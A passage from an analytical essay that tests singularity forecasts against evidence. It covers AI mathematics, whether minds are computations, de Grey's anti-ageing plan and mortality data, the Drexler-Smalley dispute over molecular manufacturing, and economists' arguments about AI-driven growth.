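Klainerman also argues that AI learns from finished texts, which leave out the images and guesses that led to them. This is a handicap, but students share part of it, since they learn Galois's theory from books without seeing how he arrived at it. Machines can also learn without texts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that Klainerman himself cites, became far better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself.

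Proofs and concepts are also harder to separate than the contrast between Abel and Galois suggests. Galois developed his ideas to settle which equations have a formula, so he reached the concept by working on a problem. Klainerman accepts that a proof may solve a major conjecture "through a new conceptual idea", and he looks forward to studying machine-made proofs for ideas that apply beyond the original problem. If he finds some, a machine will have done part of the work he now reserves for people.

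Klainerman's expectation will look doubtful if mathematicians start using definitions from AI proofs to solve unrelated problems, and Tsimerman's will look doubtful if they find only enormous calculations for several more years. It is too early to tell. Galois's main paper was not published until 1846, 14 years after his death, so a few weeks without a machine-made equivalent is hardly evidence. Klainerman's essay does not name a discovery that would change his mind, which makes his position harder to test than Tsimerman's.

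AI currently matches or exceeds the best people at proving many statements that people have already formulated. Most critics of Kurzweil expected much less by 2026. The result refutes the general claim that a machine must understand or copy the brain to do first-rate intellectual work. It does not show that machines can match every human achievement, and this is most doubtful for work that nobody can mark right or wrong.

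### Are minds computations?

A machine may get the same result as a person in a completely different way. An aeroplane flies faster than a bird, but it uses engines instead of flapping its wings. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore poor evidence that mathematicians' minds are computations, and it will remain valid even if minds turn out to be something else.

Klainerman rejects the idea that a mind is a computation. He thinks that taste, empathy, faith and moral sense do not appear to reduce to algorithms, that human thought depends on living in a body, and that reality includes more than the physical world. He compares the mind to software, which needs hardware but is not explained by a description of it, and to the music a radio plays, which comes from somewhere else.

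The comparison with software works against him, because a program is a computation, and people who think the mind is a computation have always placed it at the level of the program. The comparison with a radio does not fit the evidence from brain injury well. A stroke can take away the ability to recognise faces while sparing the ability to recognise objects, which is hard to explain if the brain only receives what something else produces. The point about bodies is stronger, because hunger and fear do shape what people find worth thinking about, and a system trained on text has neither. But a computer might be able to model the body's influence on thought, so thought's dependence on the body does not by itself settle the question.

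Emulation could supply more direct evidence. If researchers measured everything that seems to matter in a worm's 302 neurons, and a model built from those measurements did not behave like the worm, they would have reason to suspect that nervous systems do something computation does not capture. A model that behaved like the worm in situations its builders had never tested would count in favour of the computational view, and the fruit-fly work is a modest start towards such a model. Even a perfect copy of a human brain's behaviour would not settle whether the copy had experiences or whether it was the same person, as Prisco's plan to be uploaded required.

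## Can ageing and manufacturing be solved on an engineering timetable?

Forecasts of longer lives and material abundance depend on whether people can repair the body and place molecules precisely. Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge computer scientist who taught himself biology, said that repairing the body was a matter of engineering, and Eric Drexler said much the same about placing molecules. People can fund and schedule engineering in a way that they cannot schedule discoveries, so if only engineering remains, it is reasonable to ask when it will be finished.

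### Repairing damage instead of slowing it

In the early 2000s, most biologists who hoped to lengthen life wanted to slow ageing. Many animals live longer on a very low-calorie diet, and several laboratories were looking for drugs that would imitate this effect and add perhaps 20% to human life. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, expected less from such drugs because he thought a long-lived species would gain about as many extra years as a short-lived one, not the same percentage. He proposed periodically repairing the damage that the body's chemistry causes, without changing the chemistry itself. He called the plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS, and listed seven kinds of damage.

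| Damage that builds up | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body does not replace them | Add stem cells, or substances that make cells divide |
| Worn-out cells refuse to die and harm their neighbours | Kill them selectively |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus, which de Grey thought mattered only through cancer | Delete the genes for telomerase, an enzyme most tumours need to keep dividing |
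| Mutations in mitochondria, the cell's power plants | Put spare copies of the mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
| Waste inside cells | Add microbial enzymes that digest it |
| Waste between cells | Train the immune system to remove it |
| Chemical links that stiffen tissue | Give drugs that break the links |

Some of these treatments are much more drastic than others. Removing telomerase, for example, would leave a patient needing fresh stem cells about every ten years, because healthy skin, gut and blood also need it.

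The plan is attractive because a repairer needs to know only what each kind of damage is and how to remove it, not how it arises. *The machine-like repair of aging*, a philosophical study of SENS, identifies three assumptions behind the plan. They are that people can repair ageing, that reversing all the molecular damage would make a body young again, and that an organism is a sophisticated machine. De Grey can do without the third assumption, as Prisco could in his defence of uploading, but he needs the second. If his list of seven kinds of damage omits one that kills people at 110, they will still die at 110 even if the seven are repaired perfectly.

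His answer was that the list did not have to be complete at the start. Therapies that gave a 60-year-old another 20 healthy years would also give researchers 20 years to deal with whatever came next.

### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress at which a person's remaining life expectancy stops falling as they age. Anyone can work out roughly how fast that is. Through most of adult life, the risk of dying within a year doubles about every eight years of age. Suppose that medicine also cuts the death rate at every age by a fraction c each year. The risk for someone aged x in year t is then

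m(x, t) = m₀ · 2^(x/8) · (1 − c)^t

Here m₀ sets the overall level of risk. A person grows one year older with each calendar year, so each year multiplies their risk by 2^(1/8) × (1 − c), or about 1.09 × (1 − c). The risk stays constant when c is 8.3%. De Grey used the same reasoning with a round figure of 10%.

The next table starts with someone whose risk of dying this year is 1%, roughly that of a 60-year-old American.

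| Yearly cut in death rates | What happens to this person's risk | Years until an even chance of having died |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 8 years | 23 |
| 1.2% | Doubles every 9.3 years | 25 |
| 5% | Doubles every 20 years | 35 |
| 8.3% | Stays at 1% | 69 |
| 10% | Falls by about 2% a year | Never: about 58% would not die at all |

The absurd-looking result in the last row comes from applying the cut to every cause of death, including car crashes, for ever. But the table explains why de Grey could write that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. When progress is near 8% a year, a slightly faster pace lengthens life enormously. Progress at 5% a year would be exceptionally fast by historical standards, but would add only 12 years to this person's life.

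The 1.2% row is the observed rate. In the world's longest-lived populations, death rates above age 65 fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019, according to a study by the public-health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024), a post on a website that campaigns for longer lives, quotes the study at length. Escape velocity would have required a fall of 92% over those 29 years, an annual rate of decline about seven times the observed one.

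De Grey was counting on a series of new therapies, each worth about 20 years, rather than on existing medicine. Under the eight-year rule, halving death rates gives everyone the risk of a person eight years younger, so gaining 20 years requires cutting death rates by 82%, and gaining another 20 requires cutting the remaining rates by 82% again. Fight Aging! estimates that it would take 20 years or more to measure how far a new therapy extends healthy life in patients. The second generation of therapies would therefore have to be ready at about the time researchers learned how well the first had worked. Researchers could go faster by measuring damage directly, but only if less damage reliably meant longer life, and the therapies are supposed to test that assumption.

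### Twenty-eight biologists and a challenge

In November 2005, the biologist Huber Warner and 27 other researchers on ageing rejected SENS in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They pointed out that none of its therapies had ever extended the life of any organism on its own. They also accused de Grey of treating unsupported ideas as scientific.

De Grey's reply, *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005), opens with Lord Kelvin's 1895 declaration that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. De Grey argued that Warner's group had confused science with engineering. As an analogy, he noted that the separate parts of a car do not move when someone pours burning petrol on them, and that Henry Ford did not warn his customers about this. He said that SENS had never claimed to be complete in every detail, and that the Apollo programme and the human genome project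 had also been incomplete at their outset. He added that the critics had read little of his work. By his account, they had promised to impress readers with evidence that a drug could undo one aspect of ageing, but researchers had already published that evidence repeatedly and begun clinical trials of the approach.

The comparison with Ford is half right. A therapy that removes one cause of death may add little to lifespan while six others remain, so a failure to extend life would not prove it useless. But Ford could test an engine on a bench, and other people's cars were already on the road. De Grey was proposing to combine seven repairs, most of which nobody had yet made to work separately in an old animal. One of them has since passed the test that Warner's group set. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay on the biology of ageing, includes the clearance of worn-out "zombie" cells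 among the interventions that have lengthened animals' lives. This gives de Grey's list some support, and it also shows that the biologists were right that researchers could test a single repair.

Kelvin is weaker support. People remember the sceptics who were wrong, and nobody quotes the ones who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines.

The magazine *Technology Review* and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to create, offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Live Science reported that five teams entered and three met the terms. The five judges included Craig Venter, who had led one of the two efforts to sequence the human genome, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. In July 2006 they ruled that nobody had won. Myhrvold, summarising the decision, placed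 SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas", and Venter added that its proponents had not made a compelling case either. The judges also observed that most radical ideas turn out to be wrong, as quoted in the blog post *SENS survives Pontin's challenge (2006)*.

The magazine still paid $10,000 to the biologist Preston Estep and colleagues, whose entry the judges thought most eloquent. The foundation's director called the payment a smokescreen, arguing that the challengers had simply lost.

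Estep (2006) disputed the verdict in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complaining that none of the judges had relevant expertise and that they had ignored evidence of misrepresentation. The strongest evidence concerns some genes that should stay switched off in mouse cells but come on as the mice age. De Grey had cited one experiment as suggesting that this process slows down in older animals, which would make it a less important cause of ageing. Estep checked the figures and found the slowdown only in mice with a mutation. In normal mice, the change kept increasing at every age tested, in both tissues.

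The misread graph bears on whether the list of seven is complete, but it does not make the research plan pseudoscience, which was Estep's word and one that the judges disliked. De Grey had assumed that mutations in the nucleus, and faulty gene switching of this kind, mattered only through cancer. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* models how long people would live if the only mechanism of ageing left were the mutations that accumulate in ordinary cells. The median lifespan would then be somewhere between 146 and 194 years. The model assumes no transplants and no therapy that reduces mutations, so its "upper bound" applies only to people who have neither. But if it is roughly right, SENS in its original form could double the human lifespan and still fall far short of 1,000 years.

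The terms of the challenge were very favourable to de Grey. An idea can deserve debate even if it has only a one per cent chance of working, and the judges said nothing about whether or when SENS would succeed.

### How the dates travelled

De Grey's timetable in 2004 was more careful than the one people attributed to him. He thought there was a high probability of "robust mouse rejuvenation" within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. By this he meant tripling the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal one. A mouse that would normally die at three years old would start treatment at two and die at five. For humans, he wrote that effective therapies were probably at least 25 years away and could certainly take 100, and he gave no central date.

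The lower end of that range got most of the attention. A 2005 profile in MIT Technology Review said de Grey thought success was possible in as little as 25 years. The following year, Live Science reported his claim that people could eliminate the harmful effects of ageing within 25 years, but left out the upper end of the range. De Grey did correct the impression that therapies were imminent, writing in *Aubrey de Grey Responds* (2005) that even he did not expect them for at least 20 years. But in the abstract of *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), he said that the plan could work within decades, "leading to four-digit lifespans of many people alive today". A letter to Times Higher Education called him "long on hyperbole and short on science". These passages suggest that the hyperbole came from both de Grey and the reporters who covered him.

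The ten years allowed for mice ended in 2014 without such a result. Funding never came close to the $100 million a year that the forecast assumed, so nobody can say whether the forecast would have been right.

### What death rates show

Olshansky has forecast the opposite since 1990, when he predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medical progress sped up. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* he recalls predicting that life expectancy would plateau at about 85 years, or 88 for women and 82 for men.

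He checked this in a 2024 study in *Nature Aging*. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. Improvement slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made their large gains recently. Even in Hong Kong, whose people live longest, they expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. For the United States, they expect 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys to do so. Another 30% fall in old-age death rates over the next three decades would add only two and a half years to life expectancy at birth.

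The study uses an unusually modest definition of "radical life extension": a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade, the pace rich countries kept up for much of the twentieth century. De Grey's version requires gains several times faster, so a population that is missing the study's target is far short of his.

Olshansky calls the result "a definitive yes" to his 1990 prediction. It does confirm the slowdown he predicted, but not yet the plateau, because Hong Kong had only just reached his figures by 2019, and a ceiling can be properly tested only after a population has been close to it for some time. By the study's calculations, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 under radical life extension. Olshansky hoped readers would find this ridiculous. It does look ridiculous, but how unlikely it is depends on how unlikely the causes of such life extension are.

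*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimates cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in the same year, for those born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. This avoids a known weakness of ordinary life expectancy, which describes an imaginary person who lives a whole life at this year's death rates. Most members of recent cohorts are still alive, so the paper forecasts their remaining mortality with six methods.

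For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the longest-lived country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The study's six forecasting methods instead give a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years for later cohorts, which is 37% to 52% less, and no cohort in the study is forecast to live to 100 on average.

The researchers then tested whether their methods were too pessimistic by forecasting how long the cohorts of 1919 to 1938 would live, as if this were unknown, and comparing the forecasts with the actual lifespans. One widely used method's forecasts were 2.4 years too low on average, an error nearly as large as the three-year shortfall it predicts for the next cohorts. Another method was off by only about four months, and it predicts a shortfall of almost three years. Pessimistic methods may therefore explain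 some of the slowdown in some of the forecasts, but not all of it.

The source of the slowdown matters more for de Grey. In Switzerland, which Andrade and colleagues analysed by age, children under five account for 54% of the slowdown, everyone under 20 for 70%, and people over 60 for only 5%. Child deaths in rich countries are now so rare that preventing the rest would hardly raise average lifespan. When the researchers doubled the future rate of improvement at every age, the yearly gain in Switzerland was still only 0.32 years.

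This is a strong argument against expecting the old rise in life expectancy to continue by itself. The physician Peter Attia's website goes further and treats Olshansky's data as evidence that people are approaching a biological limit. Andrade and colleagues say their findings are not evidence for or against such a limit. They are right to be cautious, because having few child deaths left to prevent is almost no evidence of how long an old body can last.

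Neither study can rule out a new kind of therapy. The death rates of 1990 to 2019 come from a period when doctors treated cancer, heart disease and strokes one at a time and nobody had a treatment for ageing itself, and a forecast based on them assumes that this will continue. Olshansky and his colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to justify any number for the effect of medical advances that do not yet exist. That difficulty also applies to advocates' numbers, although advocates sometimes treat the acknowledgement as a concession in their favour.

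### Is medicine speeding up?

The best reason to expect something new is that biologists can now alter ageing in animals in several ways, and computers have become very good at designing molecules. Reprogramming, the most ambitious of the animal methods, uses proteins that can turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell. The doses are meant to make the cell younger without changing its type. In January 2026 US regulators cleared Life Biosciences to try this in people, starting with two diseases of the optic nerve.

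AI has helped at the design stage. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a language model had redesigned two of the reprogramming proteins, and that cells given the new versions showed more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells given the originals. That summer Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies its software designed from scratch bound to their targets, compared with well under 1% for earlier methods, so a laboratory that once screened thousands of candidates could now make about 20.

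By 2025, Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib had taken such work furthest in patients. One AI system picked out a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people, and another designed rentosertib to block that protein. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. The result is encouraging, although the high-dose group had only 18 people.

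In that project, finding the target and the molecule took about 18 months. Getting from there to the published results of a small trial took more than four years, and larger trials still had to follow. If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test, designing it instantly would shorten the whole process by a third. Treatments for ageing are harder to speed up than most, because the outcome that matters takes decades to observe.

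AI could make a bigger difference by choosing better candidates, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had completed trials by the end of 2023 and found that 21 of 24 passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal, though ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion. So far, the evidence supports claims of faster design, and a forecaster who claims faster cures has to show that the gain carries over to patients.

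Specialists' disagreements about dates can be smaller than they sound. Nature's *Could humans live to 150?* revisits a bet made in 2000, in which one researcher maintained that the first person to reach 150 was already alive. Another researcher finds this fantastical and suggests that the first 150-year-old might appear around 2150, though anyone who turns 150 that year was born in 2000. Both agree that reaching 150 will take a treatment that slows ageing.

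### Drexler's factory and Smalley's fingers

Molecular manufacturing has had no data comparable to death rates, so the central dispute was over whether it was possible at all. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule.

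In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid until the right ones collide. Drexler proposed to hold reactive molecules and push them together at a chosen spot. In one of his designs, a device adds carbon to a growing structure. Its tip carries a small, highly reactive carbon group to a strained double bond, where the group inserts itself. The tip then twists 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the group and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind. In a desktop "nanofactory", computers would direct enormous numbers of such devices, and conveyors would carry their products to larger machines for assembly. Drexler expected great productivity because a machine shrunk a millionfold can repeat its motion a million times as often.

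Smalley argued in 2001 that building molecules atom by atom would need tiny fingers to control every atom near the reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, work without them because atoms inside a molecule stay attached to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted that a factory that worked like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes need water and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. If the factory worked without water, he said, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factory contained no enzymes, and pointed out that chemists already make silicon and diamond without water. He argued that holding the reactants in position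 would replace much of what a solvent does and keep them away from anything they should not touch. Smalley responded that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the one you want. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

Drexler won the argument about molecular "fingers", because Smalley was refuting a machine that nobody had proposed. The question that matters is what range of chemistry an assembler could perform, and neither man had the evidence to answer it. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but calculations can survive scrutiny without anyone having built the device. Smalley took the lack of a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, but a strategy might still be found.

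In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler and gave the 2020s as the date, which his 2005 book repeats. Nothing in Drexler's letters supports that date. They describe a long engineering effort in several stages but give no duration for any stage.

### Heat, water and sticky surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones made a better and more modest objection than Smalley's. In his 2004 Physics World article *The future of nanotechnology*, he asked why pictures of tiny submarines in the bloodstream look wrong to a physicist. They look wrong because the artists shrank the machine without accounting for how differently physical forces affect objects at that scale.

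Water acts like an extremely thick liquid on a machine a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long. The Reynolds number, a ratio that compares momentum with viscosity, is about a million for a human swimmer and about one ten-thousandth for a machine of this size moving at a millimetre a second. The machine would therefore stop as soon as it stopped propelling itself, without gliding on as a swimmer does. Collisions with water molecules would also knock it about 30 times its own length off course every second and make its moving parts bend and shake. Surfaces attract each other so strongly at this scale that the machine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

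Cells exploit all three conditions. Proteins fold because the jostling moves them through different arrangements, and molecules that attract one another assemble into larger structures. Jones thought that people should copy evolution, which had had billions of years to adapt life to this peculiar environment. Drexler had supposed that engineers with hard materials and rational designs would easily outdo evolution's soft materials and haphazard designs.

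Jones's objection applies less to Drexler's factory than to medical nanobots. The factory would contain no water, so viscosity would not affect it, though heat would still shake its parts and surfaces would still stick together. The nanobots, which Kurzweil expects to reverse ageing, would have to work in blood, where they would face all three problems. Jones did not think that Drexler's approach contradicted any physical law, but he thought it the least likely of the available routes to deliver results.

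The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, pointed out that the contents page of *IEEE Spectrum* listed a later article by Jones with the line that such robots "violate the laws of physics". The article's own subtitle said that biological nanobots could repair the body but would be "more bio than bot". An editor had turned "very difficult this way" into "impossible", whereas de Grey's 25-year figure had been distorted in the opposite direction.

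### What people have built

At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council studied whether manufacturing of this kind was feasible. Its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, found that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions they would achieve in practice, their error rates, speed and efficiency, or which research path would lead to them. The council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. With so much unknown, there was no basis for a schedule, though the report did not endorse Smalley's "cannot".

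Experimenters have since moved single atoms by mechanical force. In 2008 a team in Japan used the tip of a microscope to swap silicon and tin atoms on a surface at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si". Placing about a dozen atoms took roughly an hour and a half. A gram of silicon contains 2 × 10²² atoms, so at that rate one tip would need some 3 × 10¹⁷ years to place them all, more than ten million times the age of the universe. Drexler had proposed devices that worked a million times a second. Even at that speed, a factory would need about six trillion devices working with almost no errors to make a gram in an hour. The experiment confirms Drexler's principle that atoms can be placed mechanically, but this is only a very small part of what his factory would have to do.

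The soft route has gone much further. In 2006 the computer scientist Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape, and others have since used folded DNA to make boxes, hinges and walking devices. In 2013 chemists at Manchester built an artificial machine that moves along a molecular track and joins amino acids in order, as a ribosome does. It took hours to form each bond, while a ribosome forms 15 or more a second. In 2022 a group at the University of Washington designed proteins that assemble themselves into axles and rotors. Jones had described fatty shells that carry a drug into the body and release it. Particles of that general kind are the soft route's most useful product and the least like a robot, and from 2020 they delivered the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 to billions of people.

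Jones picked the better route, at least for the first two decades. Drexler deserves some of the credit, since his first paper on the subject, in 1981, proposed starting with engineered proteins, and his 2003 letter listed protein engineering among the fields making progress towards his goal. The software that now designs antibodies speeds up that first stage, but nobody has used the resulting molecules to build the hard, dry machinery of the later stages.

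### What physics permits and what anyone can date

Biology is good evidence against the claim that reversing ageing or manufacturing with molecular precision is impossible, since living things already do something like both. Babies grow from the cells of parents who are often decades old, yet they start life young, so living matter can in some way lose the effects of age. Cells contain machines that build other machines with molecular precision. But these examples don't show how long engineers would need to do the same, because evolution took a very long time and left no plans to follow.

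Smalley once said that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and that one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler quoted this rule back to him.

De Grey and Drexler both cited famous projects that kept to a schedule, or nearly did. De Grey named Apollo and the human genome, and Drexler compared his studies to the calculations that preceded Sputnik and the atomic bomb. Apollo, the genome project and the bomb programme each began after the central process had already worked at least once, when the people in charge could measure how far they had to go. The remaining work was difficult and expensive, but it was mostly engineering. In May 1961, John F. Kennedy promised a moon landing, a month after Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth. The genome project started in 1990 with a method of reading DNA that had worked since the 1970s.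 Physicists had measured the neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases before anyone set up a programme to build a bomb.

SENS is partway to justifying an engineering timetable, since some of its repairs work in mice. De Grey was sensible to put his only firm date on a result in mice. If a laboratory triples the remaining life of middle-aged mice, a timetable for people will be worth debating. The nanofactory is further from justifying a timetable. Its equivalent of Gagarin's flight would be a machine that places molecules to make a working part for another such machine, and Drexler gives no date for one in his letters.

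## What do the forecasts leave out about society?

A treatment for ageing that worked in mice would still need investors, regulators and doctors before it lengthened anyone's life, and some people who stood to lose from it would resist. Critics say singularitarian forecasts leave this out by treating "technology" as one thing that advances by itself. Dale Carrico makes this a political argument, and economists have since found ways to quantify it.

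### Technology in general

Carrico holds that there is no technology in general, only particular artefacts and techniques, which people fund, regulate, advertise, repair, misuse and throw away, and which serve some people better than others. He concludes that it makes no sense to say that technology in general is accelerating, though he grants that some research programmes are speeding up for now while others stall or disappear.

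Carrico treats progress in the same way. "All progress is progress toward an end", he writes, so anyone who claims progress has to name the end, such as equality, a larger GDP or more people who say they are happy. A school that drills its pupils for examinations may improve their scores and leave them worse at thinking for themselves. Whether that counts as enhancement depends on what the pupils, parents and employers want. Carrico also complains that US senators cite futurologists on rising lifespans to argue for a later retirement age, although people who work for a living have gained far fewer years than the senators suppose.

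The claim that technology in general does not exist goes too far. The general price level is not the price of any single good, but inflation is real, and economists measure it by weighting each price by how much people spend on the good. They can average technologies in a similar way, as productivity statistics do, and then ask whether the average is accelerating. But the weights in that average depend on what people want.

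An average can also hide the factor that matters most to a particular promise. Kurzweil expects 3-D printing to end housing shortages. Printers may well make walls cheaper, but in expensive cities much of the price of a home is the price of land, and the number of new homes depends on planning permission, which neighbours often oppose. Trends in 3-D printing don't measure that opposition.

In *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, a review of Adam Becker's book, the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2026) makes the broader claim that our key problems are social, not technological. This is too sweeping, since no social reform would cure Alzheimer's disease, but it is a good objection to forecasts of abundance. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry.

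### Six weeks for a book

In *Singularity draft review*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that people whose lives centre on computers mistake their own experience for everyone's. Outside computing, he thought, technical change had "slowed to a crawl". The average American spent more time in the car on shopping and getting to work than a generation earlier. Quiggin had ordered Kurzweil's book from its American publisher and waited six weeks for it, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship, though he could download many other books in minutes.

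One of his readers objected that the delay was legal, not technological, because nobody had signed a contract for a local edition or a download. This makes the book a weaker example of slow transport, but a better one of how growth curves omit legal constraints.

Quiggin took Moore's law seriously. If computing became a thousand times cheaper over twenty years, he saw two possible results. Computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy continued as before. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had in music and photography, and each industry would then improve at the pace of computing. He estimated that technical progress in communications rose from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990. A few years of growth like that across the economy would make most current economic calculations irrelevant.

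Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price falls by a factor of k, people buy k^ε times as much, and their total spending changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). These are the results for a thousandfold fall in price.

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Total spending on it |
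|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | Falls to a thirty-second |
| 0.9 | 500 times | Halves |
| 1 | 1,000 times | Stays the same |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times | Doubles |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times | Rises 32-fold |

If the elasticity is below one, computing shrinks as a share of the economy however good it gets. If it is well above one, computing becomes most of the economy and pulls overall growth up towards its own rate. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because only an elasticity of exactly one gives steady growth for ever. The table suggests that small departures from one have a fairly modest effect over twenty years, since any elasticity from 0.9 to 1.1 changes spending by no more than a factor of two. Quiggin also suggested why the elasticity might stay near one. In weather forecasting, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper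 computing brings only steady gains.

Measuring the elasticity is difficult. In a comment on *Singularity review repost* (Quiggin, 2012), the economist J. W. Mason said that official statistics count one computer as two if it is twice as fast. If people spend the same amount each year on ever faster machines, the figures will show an elasticity of one however useful the machines are. Mason added that the dollar value of all computers in the United States rose by only 3% between 2001 and 2011, while the value of all business equipment and software rose by 39%. "Jury's in: no singularity for us", he wrote. That verdict was hasty because it rested on one decade, and technology companies have since started a huge boom in data centres.

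On 19 October 2026, Quiggin reissued the review under a new title, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), and added the line that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Nothing in the review supports that date. His argument is about how cheap computing affects an economy, and it would hold whether or not machines surpassed people at mathematics.

Six weeks later he applied the argument to AI. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks whether demand for tokens, the units of text in which AI companies sell their services, will grow fast enough to make up for their falling price. If superintelligent agents arrive, he thinks, AI will take over the economy. If AI instead transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work alone, investors will lose most of what they spent on data centres. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible"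 for now, and links to a chart that shows spending on tokens levelling off. But flat spending at falling prices implies a price elasticity of demand of about one, which favours neither outcome.

### How slow sectors limit growth

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a haircut takes about as long as it ever did. As other work becomes more productive, a growing share of workers ends up in services such as haircutting, where productivity has hardly improved.

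Suppose a country divides its working hours equally between data services and personal care, and people always want the two in the same proportion. Productivity doubles every two years in data services but never improves in care, and workers move between the two as needed.

| Year | Productivity in data services | Share of hours in data services | Total output | Yearly growth over the previous two years |
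|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | n/a |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 15% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 10% |
| 10 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.05% |

Total output can at most double, because by then almost everyone works in care. If care improved by 1% a year, the whole economy would eventually grow at 1% a year, however fast computers became.

The limit on output rises as machines take over more of the slow work. If a tenth of the original hours stays slow, output can rise at most tenfold, and if a hundredth does, a hundredfold. The limit disappears only if nothing stays slow. Economists therefore distinguish sharply between automating most tasks and automating all of them. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes this distinction from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who ask in *Artificial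 Intelligence and Economic Growth* under what conditions AI could produce a singularity in economic growth. They consider the automation of research as well as of ordinary production. Research also has slow steps, such as waiting for an experiment to finish.

The example assumes fixed proportions, which makes it more pessimistic than reality. People switch to what becomes cheaper, and many watch a film at home instead of going to the theatre. But cheaper televisions do little to reduce the need for nurses, and The Gradient cites a study of American data that found uneven innovation slowed overall productivity growth.

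A tenfold rise would also be enormous. Over thirty years, it would require growth of 8% a year, whereas American income per head has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones is more moderate. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links, and expects the tasks that machines cannot yet do to delay the effects of AI, perhaps by decades. If AI eventually takes over nearly all of these tasks, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since the end of June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

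Slow sectors limit the total gain more than they limit growth in the first few years. In the table, output grows by 15% a year at the start. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rate in the most extreme of its three scenarios, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

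The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists five conditions that would all have to hold: automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, firms find buyers and invest, AI automates research, and AI causes no cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain. Some of these conditions are linked, since an economy that automated everything quickly would probably have automated research too.

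Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline, which would make a country about twice as rich in 15 years. They have also bet that American growth per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

### AI as normal technology

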